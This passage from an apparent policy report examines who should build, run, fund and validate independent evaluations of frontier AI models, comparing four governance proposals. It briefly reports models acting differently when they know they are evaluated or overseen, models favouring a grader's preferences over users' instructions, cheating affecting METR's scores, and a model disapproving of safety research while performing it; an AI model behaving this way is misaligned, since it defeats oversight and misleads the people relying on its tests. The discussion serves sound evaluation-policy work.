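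AEF-1 also bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator, but it does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. There is no public sign that Anthropic controls Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow the arrangement. Two American heart associations handle a similar problem by letting a panel member with ties to a competing drug company join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

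Adding recent jobs, consulting and job offers to the checklist would be easy. Excluding everyone with such a history would be much harder, because so few full-time evaluators work outside the developers, and the developers are an obvious source of people with the right skills. OpenAI's protocols for the November pilots cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which may partly make up for what the checklist omits.

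Shared funding is harder to address through disclosure. Donors with stakes in AI companies could lose money if an evaluator's report frightens investors, and Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets those stakes go undisclosed. But donors who worry that AI could destroy humanity may welcome alarming findings, so the bias could go in either direction. It could also affect what evaluators study more than what they find. An evaluator whose donors care mainly about catastrophe may never study whether a model gives worse medical advice to some patients than to others.

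Bak-Coleman expects the defence that some of the billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. Both could be true, but they wouldn't answer his main complaint, which is about public trust in the whole arrangement and not any individual's motives. He applies METR's own test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

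Close ties also reduce the benefit of admitting several evaluators, which the September letter recommends. Suppose two evaluators each have a 20% chance (p) of missing a serious problem. The chance that both miss it is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If they err independently, ρ is zero and both miss the problem 4% of the time. If they share training, methods and assumptions, so that ρ is 0.5, both miss it 12% of the time. A developer that wants a useful second opinion would do better to admit evaluators with different backgrounds, perhaps including academics who don't specialise in catastrophic risk.

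### Changing who pays and who chooses

An evaluator can protect its financial independence by refusing developers' money, as METR does and as Transluce is doing for its OpenAI pilot. Developers then can't threaten the evaluator's income, but the evaluator has to rely on donors. Refusing the money also doesn't determine who chooses the questions or controls publication, as METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol shows.

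Pooled industry funding would make evaluators less dependent on any one developer. If ten developers paid into a fund according to their revenue, and the fund paid for evaluations, no single company could punish an evaluator by cancelling a contract. The companies could still act together against an evaluator that embarrassed them all, so the pool needs trustees from outside the industry, contributions that companies can't withdraw at short notice, and a rule that contributors have no say over publication. The laboratory trial of AI help for beginners in biology came close to this model, but its industry funder had a say in whether the results could be published.

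Paying evaluators through an intermediary can better protect their independence. The developer pays a fixed fee to a separate body, which chooses the evaluator, agrees the questions and pays for the work whatever the result. If the intermediary only passed on the money, it would protect only the evaluator's financial independence, and the developer could still favour lenient evaluators.

That second function matters even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a developer starts with ten evaluators, five who tend to interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour and five who don't. Each year it readmits 90% of the lenient ones and 60% of the strict ones. After three years, about 3.6 lenient evaluators and 1.1 strict ones would remain on average, so the strict share would fall from half to less than a quarter. Bak-Coleman considers future access a pressure that AEF-1 can't address, and in this example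 it distorts the results without influencing any evaluator's judgement.

State and federal lawmakers have considered licensing evaluators and requiring audits. Under California's SB 813, the state decides which private bodies are qualified to assess developers. Illinois's SB 315 relies on outside audits. The proposed federal Frontier Act would require larger frontier developers to undergo annual independent compliance audits and add a further auditing regime for the very largest, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*.

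Licensing can keep out unqualified evaluators and those with serious conflicts of interest. It doesn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient licensed evaluator, unless the regulator assigns evaluators or withdraws licences for poor work. An audit requirement forces the developer to admit outsiders and can specify in law some of the questions they must examine, such as whether the company followed its published safety rules. None of OpenAI's four assessors is due to examine that question. But if the developer hires and pays the auditor, the auditor still depends on it financially.

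None of these remedies protects publication without an explicit rule. An auditor could be well paid by a neutral fund, choose all its own questions and still deliver a confidential report. A contract or law would have to let the evaluator publish its conclusions, limit redactions to specific reasons and set a date when the redactions expire. Someone other than the developer should decide disputed cases. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a step towards this for Transluce, but it belongs to the board of OpenAI's foundation. A regulator or an outside arbitrator would be more independent, as long as the government doesn't keep the results secret for its own reasons.

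### Foundational research with unpublished data

Embedded evaluators can study the validity of tests in ways that outsiders can't. Transluce's pilot is partly foundational research, because it examines whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce can compare those tests with transcripts from earlier training and test runs, which academics never see. METR's planned work on monitors could show whether a monitor that performs well on known failures also catches unfamiliar ones.

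Evaluators can publish some of this knowledge without releasing the underlying records. Suppose an evaluator confirms 200 cases of deception in internal use and finds that the developer's pre-deployment tests would have caught the behaviour in 60 of them. The tests' detection rate is then 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 36%. The evaluator could publish this figure, the definition of deception and the method of selecting cases while keeping every transcript private. Other researchers would then know that passing the tests was weak evidence of honesty, and could look for the same weakness in tests of open-weight models.

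They couldn't check whether the 200 cases were deceptive, though, or whether the evaluator had found a representative sample. A second team could reduce this uncertainty by working inside the company and classifying a random sample of the same transcripts without seeing the first team's labels. Its results would be much stronger evidence than one team's summary, particularly if the second team had different funders and the developer hadn't chosen it.

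Developers and outsiders can also publish research together. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated or overseen. Another joint study found that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over the user's instructions as reinforcement learning progresses. Both findings bear on validity, since a test is much less useful if the model adjusts its behaviour to suit the grader. But OpenAI had to agree to the collaborations, so joint research does little to protect studies that a developer doesn't want.

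For a release decision, a trusted evaluator's private findings may be enough, because the people making the decision can read the unredacted report. But researchers who want to build on the findings need to check them. A time limit on redactions would help them do so. Two years after a model's training, many details about it will have lost their commercial value, but researchers could still use its transcripts to learn which tests failed to predict its behaviour. The embedded team would have to preserve the transcripts from the start, under a contract that allows their later release or lets other researchers inspect them in a secure facility.

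## Which rules have been proposed for dividing the work, and do they hold up?

Agreements such as those between OpenAI and its assessors divide the work for one company at a time. Researchers have also proposed general rules for who should build tests, run them, control the models and computers they need, and check the testers. Robert Trager of Oxford University is an author of three of the four main proposals, so agreement among those three is weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

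### Who should build a test?

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, compare four ways of developing an evaluation. A government institute can do the work itself, which protects classified information but is expensive and doesn't help other evaluators grow. It can hire outside experts to work alongside its staff, which adds specialist knowledge but takes coordination. Institutes or AI companies can also give grants to outside groups, including academics, who can try experimental methods and replicate each other's work, but this makes quality harder for governments to control. A developer can also build the test itself, which is cheap and draws on great expertise but creates a conflict of interest.

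In their summary, Thurnherr and colleagues mention nine criteria for choosing between these approaches, but they number only eight in their explanation. Four concern the risk: the expertise needed to understand it, the sensitivity of the information involved, how urgent a test is, and whether the test's builder has a strong incentive to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much model access it requires, what it costs to develop, what technical skill it takes, and how easily others can verify that it works.

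To apply these criteria, decision-makers would first ask who can build the test, given the expertise, information and model access it requires. Among those candidates, they would then look for one who can produce an effective test quickly and is independent enough given how serious the risk is. If a candidate has a conflict of interest, they would also ask whether a public body could detect a faulty test, and how long that would take.

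Thurnherr and colleagues work through three examples, one of which is a test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for making advanced biological weapons. The test needs rare expertise, extensive access to the model and possibly classified information, and the potential harm is very large, so they conclude that government bodies should develop it in-house.

Another test, an uplift study, measures whether a model helps novices by explaining public information. The harm could still be very large, but the information probably isn't classified. Few people know how to build such tests, and a model might help in many ways. Thurnherr and colleagues therefore want governments to fund several outside groups, and perhaps to require AI companies to develop tests that others can verify. They reach the same conclusion about black-box tests of whether a model helps with hacking, because plenty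 of people outside government understand cybersecurity.

These examples show that the type of risk doesn't settle who should do the work, since the two biology tests go to different groups. But later experience casts doubt on some of the assumptions. Thurnherr and colleagues expected an uplift study to be relatively cheap to develop and to need little access to the model. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took thousands of hours of participants' time and used models without their safety classifiers. Most of that effort went into running the study, which the criteria don't cover. However, developing and running an uplift study are hard to separate, because the trial's designers learned only by running it that far fewer people would finish than they had planned for.

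The US government has also made a different choice about hacking, assigning national security agencies to build its classified benchmark. Both approaches are defensible, because much of what a tester needs to know about hacking is public, while knowledge of particular adversaries is secret. The criteria set no threshold for how much of a test must depend on secrets before government should build all of it.

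The eight criteria also have no weights, and Thurnherr and colleagues accept that their framework isn't detailed enough to make every decision. Their worked examples consider how uncertain the risk is and how standardised the tests are, although neither is among the criteria. Two officials could therefore apply the list to the same test and disagree. Some of the 15 authors work for Apollo Research or SecureBio, which could receive the grants that the authors recommend.

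### How nine other industries do it

The two-step sort adapts *Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 paper by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues on who should run evaluations and audits of advanced AI. They compared nine systems of inspection, mostly in the United States. These cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, government contractors and power grids.

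Stein and colleagues rated each industry on seven factors. They used rough proxies for factors that are hard to measure, such as the number of Google News results for public concern and typical salaries for how rare the auditors' skills are. They then compared the ratings with how much of the auditing public bodies do themselves. Public bodies tended to do more in industries with severe or uncertain risks, sensitive information, claims that are expensive to verify, and a few dominant companies. In nuclear cybersecurity, for example, public bodies judge the evidence themselves. Private companies do most of the testing of radio devices because these are far more numerous and less dangerous.

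From this comparison, Stein and colleagues derive three steps for choosing an AI auditor. A regulator first asks how critical the audit is, then asks who has the resources, skills and access to do it efficiently, and finally chooses an auditor who fits both answers. The company under test may choose its own auditor only if the risk is well understood and the test is standardised. They conclude that public bodies should take part directly in tests that concern critical risks, require grey-box or white-box access and involve sensitive information. Private auditors under public oversight could handle simpler benchmarks and audits of a company's governance and security.

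The comparison by Stein and colleagues describes how governments have divided the work. They acknowledge that it doesn't measure whether the audits succeed, and they assume that a system works well if its auditors suit the risks. With only nine industries, a rank correlation also must reach about 0.7 to be significant at the 5% level. The pattern is a sensible starting point for AI, but weak evidence that public auditors would make AI safer.

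Only a few companies develop frontier models, so a public body could plausibly test every major release, which would be impossible with radio devices. But Stein and colleagues estimate that a country with an AI industry the size of America's would need hundreds of auditing staff. UK AISI, with more than 100 technical staff, is approaching that range, but CAISI is well short of it.

Legal powers carry over less well to AI. An airliner needs a certificate before it can carry passengers, whereas a developer can release a model in the United States without CAISI's approval. Stein and colleagues also rate public bodies as potentially very independent because the public can scrutinise them. That rating fits CAISI less well because it has published only some of its model assessments.

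The largest difference is that aircraft inspectors can usually rely on established methods, while AI evaluators often have to invent a test and can't be sure what its score means. Moving an invalid test from a company to a public body would remove a conflict of interest, but it wouldn't make the test valid. The nine industries are therefore a better guide to who should judge a release than to who should study the tests. Stein and colleagues don't treat academics as a separate group, but they suggest that academics could count as publicly appointed auditors.

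Their conclusions also leave some important tests unassigned. UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, for example, is neither a white-box test nor a simple benchmark. It concerns a critical risk, which is a reason to assign it to a public body, but it requires only black-box access, so on that basis alone a private body could run it.

### Who controls the models and the computers?

An evaluator may design a test but depend on someone else to run it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates two kinds of authority. Design authority is the power to decide what a test covers and how to score it. Infrastructure authority is control of the models, computing, data and funding the test needs.

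Adan and colleagues looked for this division in three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes. The network ran a pilot in November 2024, a test of several languages and hacking in February 2025, and a test of AI agents in July 2025. Adan and colleagues used the published reports to classify each institute's role in each test. The network had ten members and the United States missed the last test, so there are 29 records. Only 22 of them contain a documented role, because the pilot's report names only its three leaders.

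Institutes ran models in all eight cases where they led a test or part of one, but in only five of the other 14. Kenya, the network's only African member, has no documented model runs. In February 2025 its institute labelled responses in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. By July it had built ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore's institute ran these tasks on its own platform and supplied the guides for judging the answers.

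Poverty alone doesn't explain this division, because Canada has no documented model runs either. The reports also don't show that anyone kept Kenya or Canada from running models. Either institute may have preferred to specialise, and the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's.

The July test also shows why control matters for validity. AI graders disagreed with human reviewers 15% to 41% of the time, depending on the grading model. In most risk categories, they disagreed most on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues point out that the people best placed to notice such errors had the least control over the grading tools. They don't claim that this caused the errors, and the February test fits the pattern less well. Its grader disagreed with people most often on Japanese (18.9%), although Japan's institute had co-led that part of the test and run models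 itself.

Adan and colleagues also studied 12 African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. Teams that controlled the design but not the infrastructure achieved partial independence at most. One of them translated two benchmarks into six African languages but relied on companies' online services and free credits from OpenAI to test the models. Only two teams achieved high independence. One was Sunbird AI in Uganda, which needed only about 20 hours of computing on advanced chips, paid for by a foundation. A team can therefore be independent at low cost if its research question doesn't require a frontier model.

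This result follows partly from the definitions, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. They also classify a foundation grant as the evaluator's own resource, but credits from a company as only partly so, because the company can withdraw them. That is reasonable, but grants also run out, and none of the 12 projects had secured resources for the period after it ended.

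The distinction between the two kinds of authority is also useful outside Africa. A professor in California who writes tasks for a government institute to run is in much the same position as Kenya. She may get credit as an author but be unable to repeat the test when a new model appears. The institutes' network has since published a guide to automated testing, NAAIMES (2026), but it doesn't cover how evaluators should build their own tests, so institutes that want to set their own priorities will need other guidance.

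### Who should check the testers?

Control of the models and computers still doesn't show that an evaluator's methods work. Kalkar and colleagues argue that outside evaluators can't credibly certify their own methods, staff or official status. They would give these jobs to separate bodies:

- Validation institutions, such as academic laboratories or NIST, would study whether the methods work.
- Certification bodies would test individual evaluators, sometimes by slipping simulated cases into their ordinary work.
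- An oversight body would license evaluators for particular kinds of work and check the quality of what they produce. It would not run evaluations itself.
- An arbitrator would settle disputes about access, and a panel of other licensed evaluators would review disputed findings.

The evaluators would supply evidence, and others, such as regulators and courts, would decide how to act on it. Of the four proposals, only this one makes an institution responsible for studying validity, which matters because an evaluator can apply a useless test perfectly. Kalkar and colleagues point to nuclear regulation, where guidance on computer models of reactor accidents includes comparing the models' predictions with experimental data.

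Existing and proposed institutions don't follow this division. Participants in an expert workshop suggested that government institutes should test models, help develop standards and coordinate third parties, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance*. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would have CAISI license outside evaluators, although CAISI also tests models itself. CAISI would then supervise organisations whose results might contradict its own. But few people have the necessary skills, and an oversight body with no testing experience might struggle to recognise bad work.

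Kalkar and colleagues also want evaluations to cover more than catastrophic risk. They report that a draft bill from Anthropic would have the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The harm from a biased hiring system or a bad AI tutor would rarely reach that threshold. Whether a model needs an independent test also depends on how people use it. The same model might screen job applicants and draft emails, but only the screening may justify an outside evaluator.

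Another reason to study everyday harms is that they happen often enough to check a test's predictions against. Suppose scammers trick a bank's AI assistant into letting them take money from 0.2% of customers each year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 0.3% with a different assistant, researchers would need about 39,000 customers using each assistant, and a large bank has enough. Researchers can't validate a bioweapons test this way because such attacks are too rare. A good result for the fraud test wouldn't show that the bioweapons test works, but it could show which methods of building tests tend to produce useful predictions.

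The proposal's main weakness is that it depends on oversight, certification and validation bodies that, as Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge, would need to be created or given new responsibilities. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and two run a university project that develops tests of AI in everyday use, so they could benefit from a wider market for evaluation. That is a reason to check their claims about demand, but it doesn't undermine the argument that evaluators shouldn't certify themselves.

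### A decision in ten days and a study that takes a year

None of the four proposals considers a particular release with a deadline, or a long study of one test. Suppose a developer plans to release a model in ten days and needs to know whether it can break into weakly defended company networks. Separately, a research team has a year to find out whether a test of AI banking assistants, in which someone pretends to be a customer, predicts how much money real customers lose. The proposals point to roughly these answers:

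| Proposal | Release decision in ten days | Year-long study of the fraud test |
|---|---|---|
| Thurnherr and colleagues | If no suitable test exists, let the fastest capable group build one, provided that an institute can check it in time | Fund several outside groups |
| Stein and colleagues | A public body, or experts it appoints, should judge the result | No clear answer |
| Adan and colleagues | The evaluator should run the model itself, on terms agreed in advance | The team should control its models, computing and publication all year |
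| Kalkar and colleagues | A separate body should assign the evaluator, who may report that the evidence is insufficient | A validation institution should do the study |

Nobody proposes relying on the developer's word alone for the release decision when the potential harm is severe. The proposals work only if the institute or evaluator prepares well before the ten days begin. UK AISI's quickest tier of testing took one to two weeks, even with tests its staff had already built. An institute that first had to negotiate access or wait for an arbitrator would probably still be doing so on the tenth day.

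Speed and independence conflict most when the right test doesn't exist yet. Urgency is a reason to let the developer build it, since the developer's staff know the model and already have access to it. Thurnherr and colleagues would allow this if an institute could verify the test, but checking an unfamiliar test may take as long as building one. The institute might do better to run an older test that it trusts, even if that test suits the new model less well.

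The proposals don't settle what should happen if the ten days end without an answer. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to count as a proper finding, so that a developer can't pass by withholding information. They leave the consequences to regulators and others. But in the United States no regulator has to approve the release, so the developer could go ahead after an inconclusive test just as it could after a reassuring one.

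For the fraud study, most of the proposals favour outside groups with secure resources, and there is no urgent reason to give the work to a developer. The proposals differ more on whether the people who built the test should also validate it. Thurnherr and colleagues note that interpreting a result can require detailed knowledge of how the test was developed, which favours its builders. But builders who have spent two years on a test also have a reason to hope that it works. Kalkar and colleagues want builders to supply evidence for their methods and other institutions to study those methods too.

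Access to outcomes is another difficulty. Kalkar and colleagues recognise that the developer knows how it trained the model while the bank knows which customers lost money, and they want evaluators to get information from both. A rule that gives researchers access only to the model wouldn't let this team answer its question. The team would also need assistants with a range of test scores. A bank can't ethically give customers an assistant it knows to be unsafe, so the team would have to study assistants that banks already use.

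If the study finds that the test predicts nothing, the test should be retired. Kalkar and colleagues say evaluators need ways to revise or retire their methods. They leave to further research how often evaluators should update those methods and how an oversight body could tell that an evaluator has fallen behind. A developer could therefore keep citing a good score on a discredited test until a customer or regulator objected.

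### Would separation cut researchers off from practice?

The most serious objection to dividing the work this way is that people learn what is wrong with tests by running them. UK AISI staff read the transcripts of their own tests and so noticed that Claude Opus 4.6 disapproved of safety research while doing it. METR had to produce a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol and so found that the result depended on how METR scored cheating. A university group that never saw those transcripts might have spent the year studying something less important.

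Thurnherr and colleagues provide some support for the objection. They point out that developing, running and interpreting a test often overlap. To elicit a model's best performance by hand, a tester may have to adjust the method repeatedly for that model, and so develops the test while running it. Evidence from other industries also supports the objection. According to Stein and colleagues, public bodies in aviation and medicine learned from continued access to companies' information, which helped them write more standard guidelines and eventually pass some auditing to private companies.

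But people who learn from practice don't always share what they learn. Stein and colleagues cite oil companies' research on climate change and the auditors who withheld information in the Enron scandal. The objection is also weaker for public tests. The Oxford-led team that reviewed 445 benchmarks found widespread problems by reading published papers, without taking part in any release decisions.

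Full separation would best protect the researchers' time and judgement. An urgent launch couldn't interrupt their study, and they would have no test of their own to defend. But they would depend on testers for their data. The rules for sharing results are therefore a serious flaw in the plan by Kalkar and colleagues, because they would give validation institutions only anonymous, combined findings from many evaluations. Those findings might show that 8% of hacking tests produce disputed results, but not which tasks were faulty. Researchers need results for each task, and often the transcripts, to find out why a test fails.

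Joint teams could help with this problem. Stein and colleagues suggest combining government officials, publicly appointed experts and senior staff from the developer for the most complex evaluations. An academic on such a team could see a model exploit a loophole and help design an experiment about it the next day. However, a team with a release in ten days will usually postpone the experiment. Its members may also become attached to their test, and the developer's staff could influence which failures the others consider worth studying. An outside group would still have to check the team's conclusions, using the same records.

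Exchanging staff provides some of the same knowledge without a permanent joint team. An academic might spend six months testing models at an institute, while one of the institute's evaluators spends six months at a university. If a tenth of UK AISI's technical staff spent half of each year at universities, the institute would lose about 5% of its technical capacity, before counting the academics who came in return. CAISI could spare far fewer people. Stein and colleagues also propose a pool of accredited academics and private experts whom a public body could call on when it is busy. Contracts agreed in advance would speed up their appointment.

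Exchanging staff can also cause problems. Evaluators and developers' staff already share many social and professional ties, and Kalkar and colleagues worry that these ties lead to similar views about which risks matter. Moving the same few people between institutions could make this worse unless some come from other fields, such as fraud prevention or medicine. Former colleagues may also be reluctant to criticise each other's tests.

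None of the four proposals compares these arrangements in practice, so it isn't clear which would produce better research. The objection is convincing against keeping researchers away from testers and their records, but less convincing against requiring someone other than a test's builder to judge whether it is valid, because that person can still work with the builder and read every transcript. A staff exchange should therefore let academics keep using the records after they leave the institute. If a confidentiality agreement prevents this, they may return to their universities knowing exactly why a test fails but unable to publish the evidence.
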